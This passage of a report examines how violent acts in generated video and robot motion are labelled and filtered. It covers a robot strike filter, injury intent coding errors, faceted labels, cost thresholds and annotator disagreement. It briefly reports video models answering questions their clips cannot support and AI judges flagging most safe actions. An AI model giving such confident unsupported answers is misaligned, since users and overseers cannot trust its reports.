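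The guardrail also saves time by dividing the video into events, and Chen and colleagues found that one frame from each event was usually enough. One frame may be enough for a bloody scene or a visible weapon, but a frame of a punch may show a fist near a face without showing whether it landed, stopped short or followed an attack by the other person. A company that wants to treat stage fights or self-defence differently would probably need more frames, and some facts would still be missing.

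This kind of guardrail is practical mainly when a company runs the generator on its own computers. The company can check every video before the user receives it and keep a record of the request. A user who runs an open model at home can leave the guardrail out.

### The same punch at a wall and at a person

Unlike a safety measure for motion files, one for robots can use a camera and act at the moment a strike would happen. Yang and colleagues' filter, CSF, does both. It leaves the motion generator unchanged and applies six written rules, four about violence against people and one each about children and animals. It lets a robot obey "Throw a forward punch" when only an object is present, but redirects the same punch when it detects a person.

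For each rule, the generator first produces two reference motions, one that breaks the rule and one that is a safe version of the command. The filter then measures how far the current motion has moved from the safe reference towards the unsafe one:

*m = −(x − s) · (u − s) ÷ ‖u − s‖*

Here *x* is the current motion, *s* the safe reference and *u* the unsafe one. A negative *m* means the motion leans towards the unsafe side.

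Suppose two numbers describe a motion, the first for how far the arm punches and the second for how much the knees bend. Let *s* be (0, 0), *u* be (4, 0) and *x* be (3, 1). Then *m* is −3, because the motion has gone three units towards the punch. In its strictest setting, with no extra pull towards the safe reference, the filter makes the smallest change that brings *m* to zero. The result is (0, 1), which removes the punch and keeps the knee bend. Some generators need the extra pull, and a pull of one half gives (0, 0.5), which also removes half of the harmless knee bend.

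The filter applies this correction only if a rule is active. A rule becomes active when the command resembles a description of violence, or when the camera detects someone the rule protects. The second condition matters for commands that sound harmless but could hurt someone, such as "punch the wall" when somebody is standing there.

Yang and colleagues tested four generators on 28 pairs of commands, with and without a protected person or animal in the scene. The filter activated the right rule in every unsafe case. It reduced dangerous movements by 90 per cent on three generators and 80 per cent on the fourth, and it preserved between 88 and 100 per cent of harmless movements. The researchers told the system what was in the scene, so the perfect score shows only that the filter chooses the right rule when its list of people and objects is correct. The tests don't show that a camera would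 always supply a correct list.

The researchers also defined "dangerous" narrowly, as sustained bursts of fast movement with an outstretched limb, above a threshold they took from harmless motions. This is reasonable for punches and kicks, but a robot could choke or crush someone slowly without crossing the threshold.

Yang and colleagues then ran the system on a real G1 robot. It blocked commands to punch a person, blocked commands to punch a pillar when someone was nearby, and allowed the same punch at the pillar when no one was nearby. When a person came into view after the robot had started moving, the system kept the part of the movement that was already complete and redirected the rest, so the strike did not finish. They present these trials as examples and do not give a success rate for the hardware.

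The filter checks whether a person is present, which is much simpler than judging whether the strike would be wrong. It would probably block a drill in which a boxing coach holds up pads for the robot, even though the coach wants the punch. The rules make no exception for consent or self-defence. This may be a sensible default for a machine that can injure someone, because wrongly blocking a drill is much less harmful than breaking someone's jaw.

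Spectators can also be in view without being in danger. During a martial arts show in Xinjiang, a G1 kicked a boy who had leaned in close. A filter that activates whenever the camera sees a person would have disrupted the show from the start, because spectators were there throughout. To allow the show and still prevent the kick, a system would have to measure how far away each person is and how far the leg can reach. Ordinary collision avoidance already deals with such distances, so a performing robot needs both the filter and collision avoidance. CSF also doesn't yet change where the robot walks, so it can stop a punch while the robot continues towards the person.

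### Robots that are supposed to hit

A safety measure that removed every punch would make a robot fighting league impossible. China's state broadcaster staged a televised tournament in Hangzhou in May 2025 with four G1 robots, each about 1.32 metres tall. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot fighting leagues, explained*, a punch to the head or torso scored one point, a kick scored three, and robots lost points for falling. Human operators steered the robots, mostly with video game-style controllers.

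Xinhua's *Humanoid robots locked in fierce combat* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen league that began in July 2026 uses a larger robot, the 1.73-metre T800, and that 32 teams were competing for a place in the December finals. Modern Robotics & A.I. explains that the league's fights combine human operators, onboard AI and movements recorded from martial artists. A violent-word list would put recordings like these in the forget set.

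The league's opening night also exposed a weakness in relying on a camera. Zhang reports that one robot lost its head and the sensors inside it, but kept punching using the systems in its torso. Only another robot was in the ring, but if a referee had stepped in, a filter that depended on the head camera could not have detected the referee. A safer rule would stop all strikes when the robot loses its view of the scene.

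Regulators can base a restriction on the opponent instead of the movement. In October 2026, California's athletic commission ordered the fighting league REK to stop staging bouts between humans and robots after one in San Francisco left the fighter Frankie LaPenna with a hand injury, according to International Business Times' *California Orders a Halt to Human-vs-Robot Cage Fights* (2026). The commission issued the order even though LaPenna had presumably agreed to fight. Since the order concerned fights against humans, a REK robot could presumably still throw the same punch at another robot.

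## Can a label record the movement and its circumstances separately?

A faceted label can record the movement and its circumstances in separate fields instead of a single verdict. People who count injuries have done something similar for decades. In hospital records, the field for intent is often wrong, which is the main weakness of this kind of label.

### How hospitals code a blow or a fall

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the WHO's list of codes for illnesses, injuries and their causes. In CDC's *ICD Injury Codes and Matrices*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention divides the cause of an injury into a mechanism, such as a fall, and an intent, meaning whether someone inflicted the injury on purpose and who did it. Each ICD code combines the two. Statisticians separate them again by sorting the codes into a grid, the external-cause matrix, with a row for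 each mechanism and a column for each intent. These are the rows for blows and falls in Fingerhut (2002), in *External Cause of Injury Mortality Matrix for ICD-10*:

| | Accident | Self-harm | Assault | Undetermined intent | Legal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struck by or against | W20–W22, W50–W52 | X79 | Y00, Y04 | Y29 | Y35.3 |
| Fall | W00–W19 | X80 | Y01 | Y30 | No code |

The NHS's *Chapter XX External causes of morbidity and mortality* uses the WHO's wording. W50 covers patients hit, struck or kicked by another person, but excludes assault. Y04 is assault by bodily force and includes an "unarmed brawl or fight". A man's broken nose is coded Y04 if a stranger attacked him outside a bar, and W50 if a friend elbowed him by accident. Y35.3 covers a blow from a police baton. Y35.6, which covers police manhandling, is in the matrix's "other specified" row, so a researcher who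 counted only the "struck" row would miss it.

The fall row is narrower than its name suggests. In the code browser Unbound Medicine, Y01 is assault by pushing someone from a high place, and Y30 is falling, jumping or being pushed from a high place when the intent is undetermined. A man shoved over by an attacker on flat pavement would presumably come under Y04, so he would appear in the matrix among the people struck.

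None of these codes records consent or self-defence. The NHS text defines assault as injury that another person inflicts "with intent to injure or kill". If a man being choked breaks his attacker's nose on purpose, the attacker fits the definition of an assault victim. A boxer with a cut eyebrow is harder to classify, because his opponent meant to hit him hard but both had agreed to it.

Some of the missing information can go into additional codes. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027*, which apply in the United States from October 2026, provide separate codes for the place (Y92), the patient's activity (Y93) and whether the patient was at work or on military duty (Y99). An activity code could show that the boxer was taking part in a sport. But if a form has too few spaces, the guidelines give priority to cause and intent over place, activity and status, so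 the sport may go unrecorded.

South Korea's hospital discharge survey records intent, place, mechanism and activity as separate items, according to *Data resource profile*. Emergency departments in Victoria, Australia, have a separate field for the clinician's view of the role of human intent. *Violence Against Women Who Inject Drugs* used this field to identify assaults.

All these systems start with a patient. A punch that misses has no code because nobody needs treatment.

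### Twenty-seven measures of television violence

American media researchers had to label violence whether or not it injured anyone. *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children’s TV Shows* (Walsh, 1998) reports that the National Television Violence Study ran for three years in the 1990s with money from the cable industry's trade association. *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (1997) gives the first year's results, which cover about 2,500 hours of television from 23 channels. *Violence on American Television* (Hwang, 2001), a thesis that reanalysed the data, reports that the researchers sampled 3,212 programmes for the third year and found violence in 61 per cent of them.

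The study counted a scene as violent if a character used or credibly threatened physical force in order to injure a person or another living creature. It also counted some scenes that showed only the resulting injuries. An accidental fall or a karate form would not qualify, since nobody means to hurt anyone. Some earlier television researchers had counted injurious behaviour regardless of intent, so their totals are not comparable with this study's.

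The coders worked at three levels. At the lowest level, they recorded one perpetrator doing one kind of act to one target, and started a new record whenever any of these changed. If a man punches a stranger, kicks him, and then punches the barman, that makes three records. For each scene, they noted features such as rewards, punishment, humour and how graphic the violence was. For the programme as a whole, they judged realism and whether there was an anti-violence message. The 27 measures covered eight aspects of context, including the reason for the violence and its consequences.

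The levels matter because some of the context appears after the blow. A hero may throw a punch in one shot and receive a medal two minutes later. A four-second generated clip has no later shot, so a labeller could fill in the first level but little of the other two.

Hwang's thesis shows why separate fields are useful. The original researchers counted characters who were "good and bad" together with those who were wholly good, and found that these characters committed 28 per cent of about 16,000 violent interactions. Hwang wanted to study only the wholly good characters. The coders had stored the two values separately, so Hwang could exclude the "good and bad" characters without anyone rewatching the programmes.

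The wholly good characters were more likely than other perpetrators to use violence to protect someone's life, and the programmes usually presented their violence as justified. Protecting a life counts in a person's favour in a criminal court. But Hwang cites experiments in which justified violence and attractive perpetrators made viewers more likely to learn aggression, so the same motive could count against a children's programme. A single label for "acceptable violence" could therefore serve only one of these uses.

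### How often the intent field is wrong

The best evidence on intent coding comes from gunshot wounds. In *Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding*, Miller, Azrael and colleagues (2022) read the medical records of 1,227 patients at three American hospitals and classified each shooting as an assault, an accident, self-harm or a police action. They compared their classifications with the codes the hospitals' billing staff had entered.

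The billing staff coded 234 of 837 assaults, or 28 per cent, as accidents. They coded 432 shootings as accidents altogether, but the researchers agreed with only 148 of those. Vague records explain some of the errors, but the staff also coded 22 per cent of shootings as accidents when the record explicitly described an attack, such as a robbery or a drive-by shooting.

Trauma registrars, whose job includes recording how an injury happened, identified 95.8 per cent of the assaults among their patients, compared with 66.3 per cent for the billing staff. Intent can therefore be recorded reliably if the records contain enough evidence and someone has a reason to look for it. Miller and colleagues caution that their judgments are not a perfect standard, and that they and the registrars could share biases.

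In North Carolina, the results were worse. Snyder, Ising and Waller (2024), in *EMS injury cause codes more accurate than emergency department visit ICD-10-CM codes*, matched 3,401 ambulance records of firearm injuries to hospital visits. The hospital codes identified only 18.2 per cent of assaults, and a quarter of the visits had no code for a firearm. Ambulance crews' codes identified 69.4 per cent in a larger set of cases. The comparison favours the crews because the researchers determined the correct answers from the ambulance records.

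One cause is an official rule that requires American coders to enter "accident" when the intent is unknown, and allows "undetermined" only if the record states that nobody can determine it. The previous edition of the codes, which hospitals used until October 2015, defaulted to "undetermined". *Interrupted time series design* found that when the edition changed, the share of injury admissions coded as accidents immediately rose by 3.34 percentage points and the share coded as undetermined fell by 3.39. A real increase in accidents that month is very unlikely to explain this. *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* found that among young adults in 12 states, the share coded as accidents rose by 1.1 points and the share coded as assaults fell by 1.0, so the change probably also led coders to record some assaults as accidents.

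The rule isn't the only cause. Miller and colleagues found that billing staff had missed 23 per cent of firearm assaults under the old edition. They still think a default of "assault" would improve the figures, since most of the shootings they studied were assaults. Azrael presented one of two competing proposals to change the firearm default at CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee Meeting* (2024). Snyder and colleagues object that assaults made up only 51.3 per cent of the North Carolina cases, so the new default would replace one error with another. They say it could also add to the stigma on communities that already suffer most from shootings. The CDC guidelines for 2027 keep "accident" as the general default.

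These studies did not check injuries from fists, but the codes for blows have the same weakness. In the American version, W50 includes a hit by another person "NOS", or not otherwise specified, according to AAPC's *ICD-10-CM Code for Accidental hit, strike, kick, twist, bite or scratch*. A record that reads only "hit by another person" is therefore coded as an accident. *Hospital Costs and Fatality Rates of Traumatic Assaults by Mechanism* selected unarmed assaults by their Y04 code and left out accidents, so its results would omit any punch miscoded as an accident.

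Fields that describe what happened seem more reliable than fields that explain it. In *Injury registration for primary prevention in a provincial Russian region*, registry staff entered 1,696 forms twice, independently. The two versions agreed on the mechanism of injury 93.7 per cent of the time, but on contributing factors only 79 to 88 per cent. Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues (2024), in *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes*, reviewed 27 studies and found that the codes identified an average of 84.4 per cent of poisonings but only 35.5 per cent of self-harm, which requires a judgment about intent. The average Cohen's kappa for all injuries was 0.672, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

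### A label for the five punches

The label below is an untested proposal. The idea of separating movement from purpose comes from the injury matrix, and the idea of recording context in detail from the television study. CueBench uses a similar but simpler structure, a triplet of event, scene and attributes. The proposal adds fields for consent and staging, and a rule that every entry must cite its evidence.

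The example uses the same straight right-hand punch in the five settings introduced at the start. Suppose that everyone is an adult, that the first three punches land, and that a make-up artist gives the film actor a fake bleeding lip.

| Field | Outside the bar | Against a choke | Boxing match | Film fight | Karate form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Straight punch | Straight punch | Straight punch | Straight punch | Straight punch |
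| Contact | Face | Face | Face, with glove | Shown: face. Actual: none | None |
| Target | Stranger | Attacker | Opponent | Actor | None |
| Target's consent | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Purpose | To hurt | To escape | To win | To tell a story | To practise |
| Staged or real | Real | Real | Real | Staged | Real |
| Injury | Broken nose | Bruise | Unknown | Shown: bleeding lip. Actual: none | None |
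| Ages | Adults | Adults | Adults | Adults | Adult |

When the picture differs from what happened, contact and injury each need two entries, one for what is shown and one for what actually occurred. A generated video would have "generated" in the staging field, and its actual contact and injury would always be "none". The boxer's injury is unknown because a camera can't show a concussion and no doctor has examined him.

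Each entry also needs a source. For the film fight, the labeller could take the movement from joint positions. The picture would show the target, the apparent blow and the bleeding lip, and a second camera would show the gap between fist and face. The actors' contracts would support the entries for consent and age, the script would support purpose and staging, and the set medic's log would support the absence of a real injury. If the clip is reduced to a single skeleton, the labeller can fill in only the movement from the file and has to mark the other seven fields "unknown".

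### One label, two decisions

Two companies could use these labels without agreeing on what counts as violence. Both of the following policies are invented.

A video app for young children blocks any clip that shows a blow to the head or an injury. It ignores whether the people consented or the scene was staged, because a six-year-old may copy a fake punch or be frightened by it.

A stunt-planning tool offers clips for performers to copy. It accepts a clip if everyone in it is an adult, any target consented and nobody was actually hit. If consenting adults made contact, it refers the clip to the stunt coordinator. It rejects any clip in which the target did not consent.

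The table adds a sixth clip, a karate lesson in which one adult lightly punches a consenting partner on the chest and no one is hurt.

| Clip | Children's app | Stunt-planning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the bar | Block | Reject |
| Against a choke | Block | Reject |
| Boxing match | Block | Refer |
| Film fight | Block | Accept |
| Karate form | Show | Accept |
| Karate lesson | Show | Refer |

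A missing fact causes trouble only when a policy depends on it. The app blocks the match because of the blow to the head, and the tool doesn't use the injury field, so it doesn't matter that the boxer's injury is unknown.

If the app's owner later launches a version for teenagers, it could allow blows to the head between consenting adults in a sport, as long as no injury is visible. This would require one new rule and a field for visible injury, which the boxing label already needs if the picture and the medical facts differ. Annotators would not have to decide again whether the boxers had consented. A company that had stored only "block" would have to send every clip back to its annotators.

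### What the extra fields cost

If each judgment takes 10 seconds, labeling 10,000 clips takes about 28 hours with one field and 222 hours with all eight. Annotators could save much of that time by filling in the other seven fields only when the movement is a strike, a grapple or a fall. If one clip in ten qualifies, the total drops to about 47 hours. But if someone wrongly marks a clip as harmless at the first step, it gets no further attention.

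Looking up contracts or asking uploaders would take far longer than 10 seconds. The hospital studies suggest that the time saved by rushing this part isn't worth the errors, because staff paid mainly to produce bills made many more mistakes about intent than staff paid to record circumstances. A company with a small budget would probably do better to fill in three fields carefully than eight carelessly.

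Adding fields also gives annotators more chances to disagree. If two annotators agree on each field 90 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all eight fields for only 43 per cent of clips (0.9⁸). For a policy that uses two fields, they would disagree on at most 19 per cent of clips. Reporting agreement for each field would show the company which ones it can rely on. With a single "harmful" label, the company could not tell whether annotators disagreed about the contact or the motive. Separate fields do not remove prejudices that annotators share, as Duncan's experiment with the shove suggests.

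A filled-in table can also look more certain than it is. The hospitals' 432 "accidents" included both real accidents and cases in which the coder did not know whether the injury was accidental, and the code did not distinguish them. The same American guidelines handle activity better. If a record doesn't mention what the patient was doing, the coder leaves out the activity code, so a later reader can see that it is missing.

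People avoid choosing "unknown", so adding it as an option is not enough. Miller and colleagues could not determine the intent of 55 shootings, but the billing staff had coded only three of those as undetermined. The registrars coded 10 of 46 cases as undetermined and 26 as assaults. Requiring evidence for each entry might help, since an annotator would have to support an entry such as "consented". But tired annotators might type "visible in video" for every entry, so a supervisor would need to check a sample.

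The number of possible combinations is another difficulty. With 20 movements and four to six values for each of the other fields, the label has hundreds of thousands of combinations, most of which would never occur in a dataset of 10,000 clips. The injury matrix has the same problem on a smaller scale. CDC's *Implementing the International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision, Clinical Modification* (2025) places more than 3,500 codes in only 93 of the 155 pairs of mechanism and intent. Some empty pairs are understandable, such as assault by overexertion. But falls have no code for legal intervention, even though a suspect can fall while a police officer is arresting him.

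A faceted label can describe that fall even if nobody foresaw the combination, because the annotator records the movement and the purpose separately. Training a classifier on rare combinations is harder. Hwang had to merge several ethnic groups into "others" because too few violent characters belonged to them, and a developer with three clips of staged falls by elderly dancers would face the same problem. Rules that depend on one or two fields are safer than rules for exact combinations. Software can also catch impossible entries, such as a target's consent recorded for a clip that has no target.

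### Compared with a score or a banned list

The simplest alternative is a severity score, for instance from 0 for harmless to 10 for extreme violence, with each product setting its own limit. A score is quick to assign and helps decide which flagged clips a moderator should watch first. But no single score can produce the two companies' decisions in the table above, whatever limits they choose.

To see why, let *s* be the score. The children's app shows the karate lesson and blocks the film fight, so

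*s(lesson) < s(film fight)*.

The stunt-planning tool accepts the film fight but not the lesson, so

*s(film fight) < s(lesson)*.

The app's company ranks the film fight as worse because of how it looks, and the tool's company ranks the lesson as worse because the contact is real, so a single score can't match both rankings. Each company could have its own score, but annotators would then have to score every clip twice. With a faceted label, software could calculate both scores from the same fields. Those fields can't be recovered from a score, because a score of 4 doesn't show whether anyone consented.

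A list of banned movements takes even less work and avoids the fields that people most often get wrong. It uses only the movement row, so it treats all five punches the same way. For the children's app, it would correctly block four of them but wrongly block the karate form. It would be useless for the stunt-planning tool, which exists to help people plan the movements on the list.

The case for the list is strongest for an open text-to-motion model, because the developer can fill in only the movement field and a faceted label adds nothing at that stage. The other fields become useful later, when an animator puts the punch into a scene or a robotics laboratory loads it into a machine. The animator or laboratory can then fill them in, if the original label was "straight punch" and not "violent".

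## What should a labeller do when the context is missing, disputed or only asserted?

When context is missing, a labeller should look for it and, if that fails, compare the consequences of wrongly labelling the act harmful with those of wrongly labelling it harmless. When annotators know the same facts but apply different norms, keeping a count of their votes is better than keeping a single verdict. When the only context is something a user says, the labeller should record it as the user's statement and base the decision on how much harm would follow if it were false.

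Suppose a four-second clip begins as one man pushes another to the floor. The context is missing because the clip doesn't show what led to the push, but ten more seconds of footage might supply it. If the longer recording shows that the men had agreed to wrestle and that the one on the floor broke his wrist, annotators may still disagree about whether a fight both men wanted counts as harmful. More footage won't settle that disagreement. A user who asks a model to generate the same push may say that it is for a film, but nothing in the clip confirms or contradicts this.

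A company that has the longer recording can use it to check whether annotators disagree because context is missing or because the norm is disputed. Annotators vote on the short clip, watch the rest and vote again. If most of the disagreement disappears, the cause was missing context. If it remains, the cause is probably the policy or the annotators' values.

Annotators can disagree about whether context is missing at all. One may infer from a pair of gloves that two people are sparring, while another refuses to guess. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their harmful-video benchmark may reflect normative assumptions about when there is enough support to reason beyond the clip.

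### When the clip doesn't contain the answer

Annotators sometimes have context that the model doesn't get. For *Social Signal Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read social behaviour, annotators watched whole videos of up to about three minutes, but the models see only short clips. If annotators label a shove as play because the boys laugh a minute later, a model that sees only the shove has to guess. A second group of annotators could label the clips without seeing the whole videos, and the clips that the two groups label differently would be the ones that lack context.

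An "unsure" option can work if annotators have to explain their doubt. Mokhtari and colleagues reserved it for clips that an annotator could not decide on, such as ambiguous play fighting. One annotator used it for 3 of 100 clips and the other for 2 of 50. On the 30 clips they shared, both independently chose it for the same two. This agreement is encouraging, but most of the clips were clear-cut, and the instructions removed one common source of doubt by telling annotators to judge film scenes as if they were real footage.

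Models are much less likely to say that they don't know. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) asked ten video models questions that their clips could not answer. When given no video, eight of the ten declined no more than 15.8 per cent of the questions, although the prompt told them to rely only on the video. A reasoning model declined 89.2 per cent of questions about blank videos, but only 26.5 per cent when a normal video showed the scene without the answer. If a clip shows two people wrestling but not whether they consented, a model may well give an answer about consent anyway, so a company should test it on such clips before using its answers.

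*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety model with four possible actions: allow, warn, review and refuse. "Review" means asking for clarification or checking a fact, and applies when the decision depends on something the input doesn't establish. In one example, a user in a burning building needs a fire extinguisher, but its label is illegible in the photograph. The fire is a known hazard that calls for a warning, but somebody has to check the type of extinguisher.

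Their labels also record the risk and the availability of evidence separately. Otherwise, a clip with no visible injury and a clip that ends before the blow lands would both be labelled "no injury". Annotators agreed about 91 per cent of the time when choosing between warning and review, which suggests that people can make this kind of distinction.

### The cost of guessing wrong

Often nobody can find the missing fact, and the company still has to show the clip or hide it. Let *p* be the probability that the clip is harmful, *F* the cost of a false positive and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging the clip costs *(1 − p) × F* on average, and leaving it alone costs *p × M*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when *p × M* is larger than *(1 − p) × F*, which rearranges to

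*p > F ÷ (F + M)*.

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, and if a miss is worse, the threshold is lower.

Here are invented costs for a teenagers' video app that allows sparring but not assaults, and for the stunt-planning tool from the previous section.

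| | Teenagers' app | Stunt-planning tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of wrongly hiding a harmless clip | £1 | £10 |
| Cost of showing an assault | £24 | £30 |
| Hide the clip if the probability of assault exceeds | 4% | 25% |

In the earlier example, the punch belongs to an assault 5 times in 100, so "harmless" is the most accurate label. The app should still hide it, because hiding 100 such clips costs £95 (95 × £1), while showing them costs £120 (5 × £24). The stunt-planning tool should keep them, because hiding them would cost £950 and showing them £150.

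The rule needs accurate probabilities. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial moderation model on written comments. On ordinary traffic, when the model gave a 97 per cent probability that a comment was toxic, only 49 per cent of human raters on average had called it toxic. A threshold of 4 per cent is of little use if the scores are that inaccurate. A company can check its scores by counting how many of the clips that scored around 10 per cent turned out to be assaults.

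Weighing these errors against each other is also partly a moral judgment. Someone has to decide how many wrongly hidden judo clips are as bad as one assault shown to a teenager, and the judo club and the teenager's parents would probably choose different numbers. If the company writes its number down, they can at least see what it chose.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even if a detector has low error rates, most of the clips it flags can be false alarms. Suppose a website has 10,000 clips of strikes and 1 in 100 shows an assault. The detector catches 95 per cent of the assaults (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other clips (its false-positive rate).

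| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assaults | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless strikes | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, about 16 per cent, are correct. Harmless strikes are 99 times as common as assaults, so the small share of them flagged by mistake outnumbers the assaults flagged correctly.

The detector can still be useful. A flag raises the probability of assault from 1 to 16 per cent, which is above the 4 per cent threshold for the teenagers' app but below the 25 per cent threshold for the stunt-planning tool. With the error weights above, the app should hide flagged clips, but the tool should not hide a clip because of a flag alone.

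The same detector's flags would be right much more often on clips that users have reported. If 1 in 5 of those clips showed an assault, about 83 per cent of the flags would be right, and both products should act on them. An error rate measured on one collection therefore doesn't show how far to trust a flag on another.

Some detectors raise far more false alarms, even when they are given the deciding context. *WAtcher* (2026) gave ten AI judges pairs of robot actions that involved the same knife cut and differed only in the position of a person's hand. Eight judges caught every dangerous cut, but seven of those also flagged at least 86 per cent of the safe ones. The eighth, Gemini 4 Argon, flagged 14 per cent. If 1 cut in 100 endangered a hand, about 7 per cent of Gemini's flags would be correct, compared with about 1 per cent for a judge that flagged 86 per cent of safe cuts.

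Human review can reduce the cost of false alarms. If a reviewer charges 50p a clip and is always right, checking the app's 590 flagged clips costs £295, whereas hiding them all costs £495 in wrongly hidden clips. But to judge the context, the reviewer needs more than the four seconds given to the detector, such as the full recording or a reply from the uploader.

### Same facts, different verdicts

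Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement among annotators: misunderstanding of the task, unclear policy wording, and different values. A majority vote doesn't show which cause is present. Better training helps with misunderstandings, clearer wording helps with ambiguity, and differences in values call for a discussion about whose views the policy should follow.

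Clearer definitions could settle some disputes about how to label fights. In *Content Hidden Behind Execution* (2026), a study of user projects on the programming site Scratch, annotators' disagreements clustered at predictable boundaries, including the one between stylised combat and gore. A rule about red visual effects might resolve many of these cases, but not a dispute about whether two adults may agree to fight without gloves. Oesterling and colleagues point out that ambiguity and differing values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a rule can mean choosing one side's values.

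Software can help to separate disagreements over values from cases that may lack context. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had five AI agents judge 1,000 comments from a hate-speech dataset. The agents used the same model but had different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and each explained its decision. If their explanations are similar but their verdicts differ, they may be applying different values to the same reading of the comment. If the explanations differ too, context may be missing or the comment may be unclear.

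This method was somewhat better than the split in the agents' votes at finding the quarter of comments that most divided human annotators, with an AUC of 72 per cent compared with 66 per cent. Wawer and Chudziak claim only that the pattern predicts disagreement, not that it reveals the cause.

### Keeping the votes

If annotators still disagree after seeing the footage and understanding the rules, a dataset can store the distribution of their votes. Suppose three of five annotators call a consensual fist fight harmful and two call it harmless. The vote distribution records 60 per cent harmful and 40 per cent harmless, whereas a majority label records only "harmful", as it would if all five had voted that way.

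Labellers can disagree on most of a dataset. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators had classed as cyberbullying. All five chose the same severity for only 4.1 per cent of the comments, and they split three to two on another 28.6 per cent. These are written comments, so the figures for fights on video could be quite different.

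*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the subject. It uses 1,000 generated images with their prompts, 250 of them classed as violent. The researchers recruited 637 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and 20 to 30 or more of them rated each image. Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24. This overstates everyday disagreement, because the researchers deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier annotators.

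A model can learn to predict the votes, and this need not take much computation. Bisharat and colleagues calibrated models trained on majority labels, meaning they adjusted the probabilities the models gave. The standard method divides a model's raw scores by one number, chosen using examples the model hasn't trained on, to make it less certain in all its predictions. In three datasets covering bullying, abuse and irony, calibration captured most of the benefit of retraining on the votes. Two models with similar accuracy against the majority label could still differ greatly in how well they matched the votes, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them.

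Some fields need only a single answer, not a distribution of votes. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, analysed five questions about 300 posts that TikTok had removed. They used the majority answer where agreement was at least 0.667, and the distribution of votes where it was lower. Agreement was 0.81 on whether a post was political and 0.48 on whether it was intolerant. In a label with separate fields, a company could likewise keep one answer for "straight punch" and the distribution of votes for "harmful".

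Small panels give only a rough estimate of wider opinion. If 80 per cent of all possible annotators would call a clip harmful, a panel of five would still vote only three to two for "harmful" about one time in five. A larger panel gives a better estimate, but it doesn't remove biases that the annotators share.

Annotators should also vote before they see a model's suggestion. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 people label ambiguous clips from UCF-Crime, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions cut the average time by 23 per cent and made the annotators more consistent. They seem mostly to have changed where people marked the start and end of events, but the researchers could not rule out a subtler influence on the labels, which would mean that the annotators were partly agreeing with the model rather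 than with each other independently.

### When enforcement needs one answer

One objection to labels given as percentages is that a moderator must still decide whether to delete the video. Uploaders also need a definite answer, and people who upload similar fights should get the same one.

A dataset can keep annotators' votes and still produce a single decision. *Bielik Guard* (2026) trained a set of Polish text classifiers on the percentage of annotators who chose each category. For yes-or-no testing, it counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60 per cent of annotators chose that category. A company could use one cut-off for removing a fight and a lower one for hiding it from children. The stored votes could also help with appeals, since a three-to-two decision deserves a second look more than a unanimous one.

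Where to set the cut-off is still a question of values, which the cost rule can't settle. If 40 per cent of annotators think an agreed fist fight is harmful, that doesn't mean there is a 40 per cent chance that it is. The annotators know the men agreed to fight, so they disagree about values rather than about whether the men consented. Yadav points out that using a vote share as a probability turns a calculation about errors into one about how many people would object to the policy.

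Sending disputed items to a human reviewer may not save money either. In Yadav's example, a miss costs 5, a false positive 1 and a review 0.5. If raters split evenly over a comment, removing it costs 0.5 on average, the same as a review. A company that wants people to consider disputed fights carefully may have to pay for it for the sake of fairness, because a system designed only to minimise cost would send reviewers other items.

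### "It's for a film"

Users can make several kinds of claim that an AI system cannot check. *TrustMI* (2026) lists a claimed role or licence, a report that the user has completed a safety step, and material that the user summarises or quotes only in part. For a generated fight, these might be "I'm a stunt coordinator", "the mats are down" and "here is what happens in the script".

The request itself often fits more than one purpose. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a test of whether a task could serve a harmful purpose without a far-fetched story. Many tasks that involve influencing other people could, but simple arithmetic could not. A user might request a realistic beating for a drama or to threaten someone they know, and the wording may be the same.

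A user's stated purpose is weak evidence because anyone can claim it, although trusting the user is the easiest option and most users are presumably honest. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people who request a realistic beating want to frighten someone. If half of those 20 and 80 per cent of the other 980 say that it is for a film, the claim comes from 10 users with a harmful purpose and 784 without one. The share with a harmful purpose is then 1.3 per cent among those who make the claim, compared with 2 per cent of everyone who asks. Trusting the claim is reasonable when a false one would do little damage, as with a cartoon punch, but the claim adds little protection when the damage would be serious.

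Requiring the context to appear in the output protects viewers without relying on anyone's honesty. YouTube requires an explanation of graphic footage to be in the picture or sound for the same reason. But visible context is weak evidence of the user's purpose, because a model can generate a referee as easily as a punch. The requirement also suits some honest users badly, because a film director may want a fight with no visible sign of staging, and a 3D skeleton can't show such a sign.

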